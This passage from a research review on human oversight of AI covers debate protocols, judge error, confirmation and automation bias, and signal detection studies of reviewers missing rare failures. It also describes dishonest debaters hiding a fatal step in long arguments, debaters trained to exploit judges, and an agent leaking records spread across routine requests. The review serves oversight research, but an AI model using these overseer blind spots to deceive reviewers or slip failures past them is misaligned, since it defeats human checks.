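When the judge answers a question that Bob has marked, Bob may replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes. If the assumption about ε is correct, he can mark exactly the questions the judge gets wrong and correct the answers, so Alice cannot win by exploiting a human mistake. However, Bob can also overwrite correct answers. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that would survive any set of errors of that size.

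Suppose ε is 1% and Alice claims that a program is safe to run. If her case depends on one answer from the judge, Bob overwrites that answer and she loses. Now suppose she has three arguments, each sufficient by itself and resting on a different question that makes up 0.4% of μ. Bob can mark two of these questions, which uses 0.8%, but marking all three would take 1.2%, so one argument survives and Alice wins.

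Bob's rule would cover far too many questions to write down. Irving proposes freezing a copy of Bob at the start, asking it about each question as it comes up, and resetting it every time so that its decisions don't depend on the order of the questions. Sampling questions from μ shows whether the copy marks too many. However, the copy would need to have worked out its whole strategy in advance, which Irving says could be very hard. He expects, though not confidently, that something like the result holds for debaters of limited ability.

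### Which questions reach the judge

The protocol depends on what μ is, and Irving admits that his description leaves this open. A judge might be wrong on 1% of ordinary questions, all of them about code with misleading comments. Debaters trained to win may steer 30% of the final questions into that 1%. The judge would then be wrong on at least 30% of the questions that decide debates, despite being no less careful than before.

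The problem remains under both obvious choices of μ. If μ is the distribution of ordinary questions, the 1% is accurate, but Bob can mark the entire troublesome region and rewrite 30% of the answers that decide debates. Many true statements could then lose. If μ is the distribution of questions that debates produce, an ε of 1% is false. Developers can at least observe these questions by watching the trained debaters, but they may not know what counts as an ordinary question. In either case, the bound on human error is still an assumption.

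Some evidence suggests that training pushes debaters towards a judge's weaknesses. Carro and colleagues cite work by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which training with an AI judge made answers to mathematical problems more accurate, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

Wei Dai, commenting on Irving's post, asked how anyone could check ε by experiment. Many of the questions that matter have no source of correct answers to compare with the judge's. Irving gave two replies. People can sometimes get more accurate answers by spending more, for example on larger teams with more expertise and time, and if μ is known, these answers give some information about ε. This method would miss any mistake that the experts share with the judge. Alternatively, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task, then lower it a little. Irving wrote that this option "isn't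 amazing". It gives the widest safety margin that the task allows, but no reason to think the margin is wide enough.

Wei Dai also doubted that many arguments could survive Bob's interference. In Wei Dai's analogy, the judge always knows whether a given computer program will eventually stop. The questions relevant to any one program are a tiny fraction of all the questions about programs, so Bob could overwrite them all, and Alice could then establish only what she could prove without the judge. Wei Dai was unsure how far the analogy applies, and Irving didn't address it in his reply. The problem is serious if μ covers a wide range of subjects, because even a very small ε then lets Bob overwrite everything relevant to the question at hand.

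Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, wanted a much more detailed theory of human error. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed, stressed or working beyond their abilities, and many of these mistakes are close to random. Flattery and other manipulation can produce errors in a predictable direction. A single ε treats both kinds of error alike, which is convenient for proofs but doesn't help a designer work out how to lower ε.

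### Judges who already know the system's answer

Irving's judge answers each question without knowing how the system under review would answer it. Real overseers often know or can guess, which allows confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Confirmation bias overlaps with automation bias, but the belief doesn't have to come from a machine.

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) measured how confirmation bias affected people checking an AI model's work. They hired 106 freelancers to each answer 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. For every question, participants stated their confidence in each option, then saw an answer from a 2023 version of GPT-4 and stated their confidence again. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without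 help from other AI systems, and gave a final answer. Participants knew only that the model was right most of the time, not that its accuracy was 75%.

Half of the participants also received six questions, written by the same model, that were meant to help them check its answer. Participants with the questions were right 73% of the time and those without them 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Someone who accepted every answer from the model would have scored 75%.

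The guidance was mediocre. Experts reviewed the model's suggestions for the questions it got wrong, and thought only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. So we can infer little from the result about what better guidance could do.

More worryingly, participants in both groups were on average more confident in the model's answer after their research than before it, even when the answer was wrong. One participant, who found nothing that disputed a wrong answer, wrote, "I really could have answered that the answer is 100% A."

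Some of this is reasonable, since finding no objection is evidence in an answer's favour. Suppose a judge is 75% confident in an answer, and research exposes a wrong answer 30% of the time and never casts doubt on a right one. If the research turns up nothing, confidence should rise to

0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.7) = 81%.

A perfect reasoner would therefore also become more confident in most of the wrong answers. But in the other 30% of wrong cases, the reasoner's confidence would drop to zero, so average confidence in wrong answers would fall from 75% to 57%. In the study the average rose, so participants gave too much weight to what they found, or to finding nothing. Confirmation bias would produce this pattern, but so would difficulty understanding the law or the medicine.

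*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the same paper, reports that confidence in wrong answers rose even among participants who got a $15 bonus for each correct answer. It also describes ten people who did the research without seeing the model's answers. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main study, and two others scored 50% and 58%.

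Ten people are too few to show that the model's answers held the best researchers back. But the narrow spread in the main study is consistent with people relying on the same source. If they were, their mistakes would overlap with the model's, and a vote among them would be little better than asking the model.

### When deferring looks like oversight

In a preliminary experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people each answered four questions after a free conversation with GPT-3.5, an older model. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both options, in effect a debate with one turn each. People who had not read these arguments were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model alone, which was right 75% of the time. Those who had read them were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model.

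The longer version reports that people who read the two-sided arguments were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. This came from an exploratory analysis, and there was no significant benefit overall. The readers' stated confidence also predicted less reliably whether they were right.

In 72 conversations, people got the right answer even though the model had got it wrong when asked directly beforehand. In 20 of these, the model argued for the right answer during the conversation. In 40, participants drew out contradictions or pieced the answer together from several questions. That is real oversight, but it relies on the model contradicting itself. Participants would have much less evidence to use if a system were consistently wrong or lied competently.

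These results are less encouraging than those of an influential early experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people talking to a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues went back to the transcripts to see why. On MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a correct answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one, and they did best when they sent none.

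This pattern suggests that people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise trusted the model. Suppose a person answering 100 four-option questions knows 40 answers and guesses the rest, getting 55 right on average. The model gets 60 right and is equally accurate on the questions the person knows and the ones they don't. If the person keeps their 40 answers and accepts the model's on the other 60, they get 40 + 36 = 76 right. This is more than either would score alone, even though the person hasn't examined any of the model's arguments. The advantage over the model disappears once the model knows everything the person does.

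The reanalysis doesn't prove this. People may have talked longer about harder questions, which would also explain why long conversations ended badly. On the experiment's other test, about long stories that participants had no time to read, conversation length made no significant difference. Recchia and colleagues claim only that trusting the model probably contributed to the gains on MMLU.

They also caution that their own results reveal little about scalable oversight in general, because they tested two simple forms of help, with two-choice questions and judges who weren't experts. Debate over several rounds might do better, and experts might show less bias. They recommend that future studies compare any method with an adviser that argues for whichever answer it believes. In most earlier experiments, researchers made the adviser argue for a wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always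 trusted it would be right only 50% of the time, which is much easier to beat.

### Experiments with human debate judges

In late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues took up Irving and Askell's call for research on the human side of AI safety. *Writeup* describes their study of how evaluators at OpenAI could get correct answers from experts without being experts themselves. Dishonest debaters could win by using an ambiguous term and settling on its meaning only after the honest debater had replied. The researchers responded with cross-examination, in which a debater can question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy doesn't know what came later, so it can't adapt its definition. Irving's frozen copy of Bob is based on the same idea. Human debaters can only approximate such a copy, since nobody can restore a person to an earlier state of mind.

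*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. Suppose one step in a 1,000-step argument is false. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong without knowing which step fails, and a judge who checks 10 steps at random has a 1% chance of finding it. The honest debater can insist that there must be an error somewhere, but a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument. More careful judges would not solve this, because every step they check may be correct. Barnes and Christiano had no fix at the time, but theorists have since proposed a protocol that avoids the problem under some conditions. UK AISI has asked researchers to try it with human participants.

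Michael and colleagues (2023) obtained better results with experienced debaters, most of them from New York University's student debate team. The debaters had read a story, while the judges saw only the short passages the debaters quoted. According to slides from *alignment workshop 2023* (2023), judges reached the right answer 84% of the time, significantly more often than with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an assigned answer that may be wrong. The debates were also only 68% as long. But the judges could rely on verified quotations from the hidden text, and many questions in AI oversight have no equivalent source of evidence.

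Later experiments used AI debaters to test whether people would give up beliefs they already held. Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited judges with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 and climate change. Judges were 4 to 10% more accurate with debate than with a single adviser. On COVID-19 claims, accuracy rose by up to 15% among people with mainstream views and by about 5% among sceptics who had started out wrong. Debate therefore helped less when judges' prior beliefs were wrong, which is when overseers most need help.

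The 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues also recorded what judges believed beforehand. Judges who read a debate went from 41% correct to 58%, a significant improvement, whereas those who questioned a single adviser went from 51% to 49%. The debate group's gain is smaller than it looks because they began below chance. Replacing their first answers with coin tosses would have raised their accuracy to 50%, about half of the improvement. The final 58% is also modest accuracy for judgements that would be used to train a system.

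After the debate, some judges answered a question on a related point instead of the one debated. They too were right 58% of the time, but this was not significantly better than chance, so it remains uncertain whether the debate corrected their wider beliefs. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them. The questions were simple in structure and hard only because the subjects were unfamiliar.

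Debate helped AI judges less consistently, improving the accuracy of some models and reducing that of others. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helps AI judges only when the debaters are better than the judge at recognising correct answers. Results with AI judges are therefore a poor substitute for experiments with people.

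The debaters in the 2026 experiment argued for statements that the researchers had assigned, and none had trained against the judges. The results therefore show how people judge a typical debate, not one in which the debaters have learned what errors people make. Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) consider debates with such trained debaters the crucial case, and argue that juries whose members have different biases would be harder to exploit. The experiment's votes are early evidence that juries can work, but only against debaters who weren't looking for a weakness that all the jurors shared.

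## Noticing rare failures

The judges in these debates knew that one of the two statements was wrong. A developer who approves a coding agent's commands has no such warning, and may see hundreds of harmless requests before a dangerous one. Psychologists have studied this kind of task since the 1940s, using radar screens, X-ray images and baggage scanners, and they usually analyse it with signal detection theory.

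The theory assumes that every case gives the observer some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Harmful cases give more evidence on average, but the amounts overlap, so a harmless command can look alarming and a harmful one can look routine. The observer raises an alarm whenever the evidence passes a certain level, called the criterion. An alarm about a harmful case is a hit, and an alarm about a harmless one is a false alarm. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average evidence from harmful cases and from harmless ones. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses the simplest version of the theory, in which both kinds of evidence follow normal curves of equal width and d′ is a number of standard deviations. Two observed rates are then enough to calculate the sensitivity d′ and the criterion c:

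d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a rate into standard deviations, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. Someone who catches 84% of harmful cases and objects to 16% of harmless ones has d′ = 1 − (−1) = 2 and c = 0, a neutral criterion. A positive c means the person needs more evidence before objecting.

### Ten harmful actions in 10,000

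Suppose an AI system takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, and the reviewer has a d′ of 2.

| Reviewer's criterion | Harmful actions caught | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | about 8 | about 1,590 | 84% |
| Strict enough to hold false alarms to 1% | about 4 | about 100 | 98.9% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 99.9% |

The reviewer with the highest accuracy prevents none of the ten harmful actions. With the neutral criterion, only one alarm in about 190 concerns a harmful action, so time spent following up alarms is mostly wasted. With the stricter criterion, one alarm in 28 does, but six of the ten harmful actions go ahead.

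Which criterion is better depends on the stakes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which is about testing how well people work with AI, gives the standard formula. Reviewers should object when the evidence is at least L times as likely to come from a harmful action as from a harmless one, where

L = (harmless actions ÷ harmful actions) × (stakes of a harmless action ÷ stakes of a harmful action).

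The stakes of an action are the benefit of judging it correctly plus the loss from judging it wrongly. In the example there are 999 harmless actions for every harmful one, so the neutral criterion, where L = 1, is best if the stakes are about 1,000 times as high for a harmful action as for a harmless one. The stricter criterion is best if they are about 70 times as high. If the stakes were equal, the reviewer should approve nearly everything, and would catch fewer than 1 in 100 harmful actions. So a reviewer who lets most failures through isn't necessarily careless, because each objection may take up the reviewer's time while the harm from a missed failure falls on somebody else.

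Incentives and instructions mainly affect the criterion. Training people to recognise dangerous commands, or showing them what a script contains before they approve it, mainly affects sensitivity. If better training raised d′ from 2 to 3, the stricter reviewer would catch 7 or 8 harmful actions instead of 4, still with about 100 false alarms. A manager could get the same number of catches by threatening to punish misses, but with d′ still at 2 there would be about 920 false alarms. A designer can also make failures less rare among the actions reviewed. A filter that removed nine in ten harmless actions and no harmful ones would cut the neutral reviewer's false alarms to about 160, but if it did remove a harmful action by mistake, nobody would review that action.

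Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of d′ for developers. If nearly all ordinary permission requests are harmless, the 3% that users reject is a false alarm rate. Using the 13.6% of testers who refused the dangerous command as the hit rate gives a d′ of about 0.8. At that sensitivity, a neutral criterion would stop about 65% of dangerous commands but also 35% of harmless ones, which few developers would tolerate. The two rates come from different people, and users also reject commands that are merely unwanted, so the true d′ could be quite different. But the estimate suggests that telling developers to be more careful would achieve little unless they could also see more of what a command does.

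### Long watches

During the Second World War, radar operators on anti-submarine patrols missed more signals the longer they watched. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth built a laboratory version of their task, in which participants spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank clock face in regular steps. Occasionally the pointer made a double step, and participants had to press a key when they saw it. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than 25% in each later half-hour.

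Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. According to *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), later research has found that detection gets worse as the watch gets longer and as the signal gets rarer. FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013) describes a security-camera simulation in which participants missed about 45% of threats when only two occurred in two hours.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. One theory is that watching is hard work because it requires one decision after another, with no pause for attention to recover. People do tend to describe these tasks as demanding and stressful. The rival theory is that people have too little to do, so their minds drift. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 60 people searched for targets that appeared in either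 10% or 50% of displays, and attributes most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering. This supports the second theory only indirectly, since participants did a series of separate searches rather than one continuous watch.

It is also possible that observers can recognise a signal just as well, but demand more evidence because they have learned that signals are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites early vigilance experiments in which the frequency of signals affected only the criterion, meaning how much evidence observers needed before reporting a signal.

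How shifts should be planned depends on which explanation is correct. Overloaded observers need rest or a slower stream of cases, and bored ones need more varied work. Neither change would necessarily help observers whose criterion has drifted. Anthropic's testers refused less often as a session went on, which fits all three explanations. Telling them apart would require at least knowing how often the testers refused harmless commands at each stage.

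### Rare targets in plain view

Mackworth's double step lasted only a moment, whereas an X-ray image or a permission request stays on the screen until someone decides. People still miss rare targets. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) describes experiments in which untrained observers looked for tools in images as cluttered as baggage X-rays. When the researchers reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. This increase in misses when targets are rare is called the low-prevalence effect.

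Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) inserted 100 mammograms, 50 of them showing cancer, into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. When six of them later read all 100 cases in a single laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer, they missed 12%. Each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic was found by at least one of the six in the laboratory, and seven were found by all six.

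Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the laboratory differed from the clinic in more than the frequency of cancer. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on the result. One would expect this to make them less careful, but they did better than in the clinic.

The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, but the difference was not statistically significant. Fewer hits and fewer false alarms suggest that the radiologists used a stricter criterion in the clinic. They may also have been less sensitive there, since the rates imply a d′ of 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, but the study was too small to settle this.

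Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that rarity shifted the criterion by 1.8 standard deviations on average, with no reliable change in sensitivity. Professionals were affected about as much as novices. The true shift may be smaller, because the largest effects came from small studies and more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

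The shift was larger when participants learned after every decision whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect nothing. Caruso and colleagues conclude that laboratory studies may overstate the effect for jobs with little feedback. In some classification tasks without feedback, the criterion moves the other way, and people start to count milder cases as targets. A developer using a coding agent is probably closer to the condition with feedback, because an approved command usually runs at once and nothing visibly goes wrong.

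How often each kind of target appears also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on about 200 million trials from a phone game in which players search luggage for 78 forbidden items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The players were not professional screeners, but if the pattern carries over to AI oversight, reviewers could miss most failures even when the overall failure rate is 1%, because that 1% may consist of dozens of different failures that each occur once in several thousand actions.

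The effect doesn't appear in every study. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare lesions, possibly because the task was easy. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff showed that people often answer "nothing there" too quickly, and that letting them correct their last response eliminates most of these misses. An undo button could help a developer who presses "approve" out of habit, if the command's effects are reversible.

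### Test cases, rotation and second readers

Airports in many countries insert test cases into baggage screeners' normal work. A system called Threat Image Projection adds an image of a gun or explosive to the X-ray of a real bag and immediately tells screeners who spot it that it was a test. Screeners who miss too many have to retrain. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could audit radiologists in a similar way. Anthropic's substituted command was in effect a test case too.

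Test cases can also improve detection, but mostly of the targets they contain. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to look for a rare letter T or O among similar letters, and mixed in extra test displays that always contained one of the two. In one experiment, four-fifths of the test displays showed one letter and a fifth showed the other. In the ordinary displays, detection of the first letter rose from 71% to 79%. Detection of the second rose from 67% to 70%, a change that was not significant. In another experiment, detection of a letter that never appeared in the test displays did not improve. Eye tracking showed that participants looked first at shapes resembling the letter that came up most often, which may explain these results.

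For AI oversight, this would mean that planting commands that delete files teaches reviewers to look for deletions, but may not make them more likely to notice a command that leaks a password. Becker and colleagues think varied test cases might prime people for a whole category, such as weapons, but they haven't tested this. They chose their letters to be as different as possible, which may have made the benefit unusually narrow.

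Test cases are also a weak measure of an individual reviewer unless that reviewer sees many of them. Catching three out of three gives an observed hit rate of 100%, which would make d′ infinite, but three cases are too few to establish that the reviewer's true rate is 100%. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the usual correction, which adds half a case to the hits and a whole case to the total, for a rate of 3.5 / 4, or about 88%.

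Rotation counteracts the vigilance decrement. Mackworth's participants kept up their initial performance when they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest. But rotation doesn't make failures any less rare, so it may not help with the low-prevalence effect, which appears even when people work at their own pace.

Becker and colleagues cite one study in which adding a second reader reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which it did not. *Errors in visual search* suggests that a second look should catch many misses of clearly visible targets, because those were almost entirely random, but may help less with hard-to-see targets, because people tended to miss the same ones every time. Test cases are not obviously better, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting them did not improve sensitivity over double screening.

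Other remedies have mostly been disappointing. Wolfe's group tried seven, including slower responses and searching in pairs. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one of them, bursts of frequent targets with feedback, improved detection, and that it also increased false alarms. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards reduce the effect, but that a target's frequency matters more than the reward for finding it.

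Becker and colleagues describe one method that removed the effect entirely. Taylor and colleagues asked people which item in a display looked most like the target, instead of whether a target was present. People therefore always selected an item, even when there was no target. The effect returned when other researchers added a second step, in which people decided whether the selected item was a target. An overseer could still use the first step to choose a few of a day's actions for thorough investigation, so that nobody has to decide from a quick look alone whether an action is a failure.

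### People checking AI output

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that overseers of AI face a signal detection task, whether they are looking for inaccurate outputs or unfair ones. Detecting unfairness is harder because someone must first choose a standard of fairness. Without one, nobody can say whether an overseer's objection to a loan rejection is a hit or a false alarm. The paper offers a framework for research and does not show how well overseers perform.

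Experiments since then have measured hits and false alarms, though mostly with errors that were not rare. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, with errors planted in about a quarter of the assessments. They caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct assessments, which implies a d′ of about 1.1. At the same rates, experts checking 10,000 assessments with 10 errors would catch about 4 of them and object to about 1,000 correct assessments. Research on rare targets suggests they would catch fewer. Noticing an error also didn't always lead the experts to change their own ratings, which they revised in 21% of cases where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right. Anthropic's experiment, with one dangerous command in a whole session, comes closer to testing a rare failure, but it produced only one observation per tester.

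The way a system presents its output can shift the criterion without affecting accuracy. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares systems that recommend an answer with systems that help users examine hypotheses, and reports that people using the second kind demanded about as much evidence as people with no AI assistance. A company that compared only accuracy could miss this difference. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies language models as overseers, notes that an overseer's accuracy can change because it distinguishes good work from bad more clearly or because it has become more suspicious. A designer should respond differently in each case.

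Overseers may also lack the time to gather the evidence. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in computer science and psychology 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases or on the kinds of answers where the AI was likely to be wrong. This makes sense if they know where the AI is weak, but it leaves failures elsewhere unexamined.

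### When the failure is hard to recognise

Radar operators knew what a submarine looked like on their screens, but people checking AI output may not be able to recognise an error by sight. *AI Mismatches* (2025) contrasts errors that anyone can see, such as a spelling mistake, with errors like an invented citation in a legal filing, which a reader can detect only by looking it up. A harmful change in a long program can be even harder to spot, since the reviewer may have to work out what thousands of lines do together.

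Loosely defined targets are harder to find, even in simple images. *How did I miss that?* describes an experiment in which people looked for both specific objects and any member of a category. When the category targets were the rarer kind, people missed 37.5% of them and 5% of the specific objects. When both kinds were equally common, the miss rates were 23% and 9%, so rarity explains only part of the gap. A reviewer looking for "anything harmful" is searching for a much broader category than any in these experiments.

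An obvious failure can also go unreported if the reviewer is looking for something else. Wolfe and his colleagues placed an image of a gorilla in a set of chest scans. Of 24 radiologists searching for small white lung nodules, 20 did not report the gorilla.

The example of 10,000 actions assumed a d′ of 2 for every harmful action. Suppose instead that five of the ten harmful actions are blatant, with a d′ of 4, and that the reviewer cannot distinguish the other five from ordinary work, a d′ of 0. The average is still 2. A reviewer who holds false alarms to 1% now catches about five of the ten. Moving to a neutral criterion adds almost 1,500 false alarms and catches about one more harmful action, by luck, compared with about four more in the original example. Measuring d′ on planted errors that are easy to recognise would therefore make extra vigilance look far more useful than it is.

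Training on human approval could increase the share of failures that people cannot detect. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* adds that safety research by AI systems may come to depend on arguments that people cannot follow at all. Reviewers could reject more of this research, but they would have no way to tell which parts to reject.

It is also unclear what counts as one case. Wolfe points out that a single cervical smear can contain thousands of cells, so one reading can include a hit, a miss and a false alarm. A long program raises the same problem, and radiologists have statistical methods for handling it. Gaube and colleagues note that some signs of trouble in AI systems emerge only in aggregate. For example, an agent might send out a few customer records with each of 200 routine requests, and no single request would look alarming. No criterion for judging single requests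 would reliably catch this, so someone has to review the whole log and know what normal traffic looks like.

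## Relying on the system one supervises

People who review an AI system's work for long enough learn how often the system is right, which affects how closely they check its work and how willing they are to overrule it. Researchers have several terms for what can go wrong.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and discount evidence against it. Green (2021), who studied government rules on human oversight, gives the example of London police who checked matches proposed by a face-recognition system and trusted them too much. Acting on a wrong suggestion, such as a false match, is an error of commission. Automation bias can also cause errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no warning.

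Complacency is the tendency to stop checking a system because it has worked well so far. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about control rooms in industrial plants, mentions that managers tried to keep operators attentive by making them write down the instrument readings. This didn't work reliably, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. These operators weren't paying attention to the readings, and they had no suggestion to accept or reject.

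Over-reliance means accepting wrong outputs, whatever the reason for accepting them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, mention experienced developers who use a coding agent to write in a programming language new to them. Such developers may be alert and sceptical but unable to recognise a mistake, so a warning about automation bias would not help them.

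Under-reliance means rejecting outputs that are right. Green's example is judges in the United States who overrule the recommendations of risk-assessment tools. It is hard to say how many of these decisions were mistakes. If a judge detains a defendant whom the tool rated as low-risk, nobody finds out what the defendant would have done if released.

Judged by results, reliance is appropriate when the overseer accepts the system's right outputs and rejects its wrong ones. Nobody manages this every time, so a practical test is whether the person and the system do better together than either would alone. But a sensible decision can have a bad result. An overseer who can't check an answer, but knows that the system is right 90% of the time, should usually accept it, even though one in ten such answers will be wrong.

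### When a supervisor makes the results worse

Suppose an AI system answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. Its supervisor corrects half of the ten errors, adding five right answers, but overrules 10% of the 90 right answers, removing nine. Together they get 86 right, four fewer than the system alone.

More generally, if the system's accuracy is p, the supervisor corrects a share c of its errors and wrongly overrules a share w of its right answers, the pair's accuracy is

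p × (1 − w) + (1 − p) × c.

The supervisor breaks even when w = c × (1 − p) / p, which here is 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.9, or about 5.6%. In signal detection terms, w is the false alarm rate, and c is the hit rate as long as every justified objection leads to a right answer.

The break-even point falls quickly as the system improves, so a supervisor who is as careful as before can start to make the results worse. If the system is right 99% of the time and the supervisor still corrects half of its errors, the pair breaks even when the supervisor overrules about 0.5% of the right answers. A supervisor who kept overruling 5.6% of them would bring the pair's accuracy down to 94%.

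This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. The supervisor in the first example prevents five errors and causes nine, which is still worthwhile if a prevented error would have done more than 1.8 times as much harm as a needless correction. The ratio can be far higher for a coding agent's permission requests, since approving a dangerous command may destroy a database, while refusing a harmless one may delay the work by a minute.

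### Experiments with people and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. It expressed differences in standard deviations so that tasks with different scoring could be compared. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

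The shortfall came from tasks in which people chose among fixed options, where it averaged 0.27. In tasks where people created something, such as text or images, the combination was 0.19 ahead. That lead was not statistically significant, and only about 10% of the results came from such tasks, but the difference between the two kinds of task was significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that in creative work a person can supply the idea and leave routine parts to the AI. In most of the decision tasks, the AI and the person each made the whole decision, and the person then had the final say. Approving an agent's commands is much closer to these decision tasks.

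Who was better at the task also mattered. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of it. One study used the same design, with equally accurate AI, for three tasks, including these two:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in images | 73% | 81% | 90% |

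The people who judged hotel reviews did little better than chance alone. They improved a great deal with the AI's help, but would have done even better if they had accepted all its suggestions. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. If this is right, human supervision adds the most accuracy where the system is weaker than its supervisor, and designers can't assume that supervision will keep adding accuracy as systems improve.

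Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, reviewed 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text, images or code. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong.

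Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. Explanations from the AI were associated with larger gains over people working alone, whereas the 2024 analysis had found no significant effect of explanations. Both comparisons are exploratory because the experiments differed in many other ways.

These averages don't settle whether a person should supervise a particular system. Most of the experiments measured general performance, and an overseer who slightly lowers it may still prevent the one error that would have caused serious harm. Vaccaro and colleagues also point out that law or ethics sometimes rules out leaving a decision to a machine. In those cases the useful comparison is with people working alone, who on average did worse than people working with AI.

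### The irony of automation

Bainbridge wrote about plants where computers had taken over routine control, while people watched the computers and stepped in when something went wrong. Designers often saw operators as unreliable and wanted to remove them from the process, but left them the tasks that nobody had worked out how to automate, including many emergencies. The designers' model of people was inconsistent, because it assumed that operators who were too unreliable for routine work could handle the hardest situations.

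Automation also takes away the practice operators need to take over from it. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, whereas a beginner overcorrects and makes it swing back and forth. After a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often. An operator who suddenly has to take over also has little idea what the process has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process.

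People also become less attentive the longer they monitor a system. Because of this vigilance decrement, plants needed alarms, but then somebody had to notice when an alarm failed. Bainbridge saw a more serious problem where a computer was used because it made better decisions than people. She concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task," because an operator can't check such decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

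As automation becomes more advanced, more may depend on the operator's contribution, yet the operator gets less practice. Bainbridge added that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. Some also worried that plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, which later generations would not have. Developers who have always worked with coding agents could similarly lack the skills that come from writing code by hand.

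*Ironies of Automation* draws on other people's studies and reports no new experiment. The comparison with AI agents is also imperfect, because an aircraft can't stop in mid-air while the pilot works out what is wrong, but a coding agent can usually wait until the developer has read the code. Slow reactions therefore matter less for the developer than for the pilot, and the greater danger is that the developer no longer understands the code.

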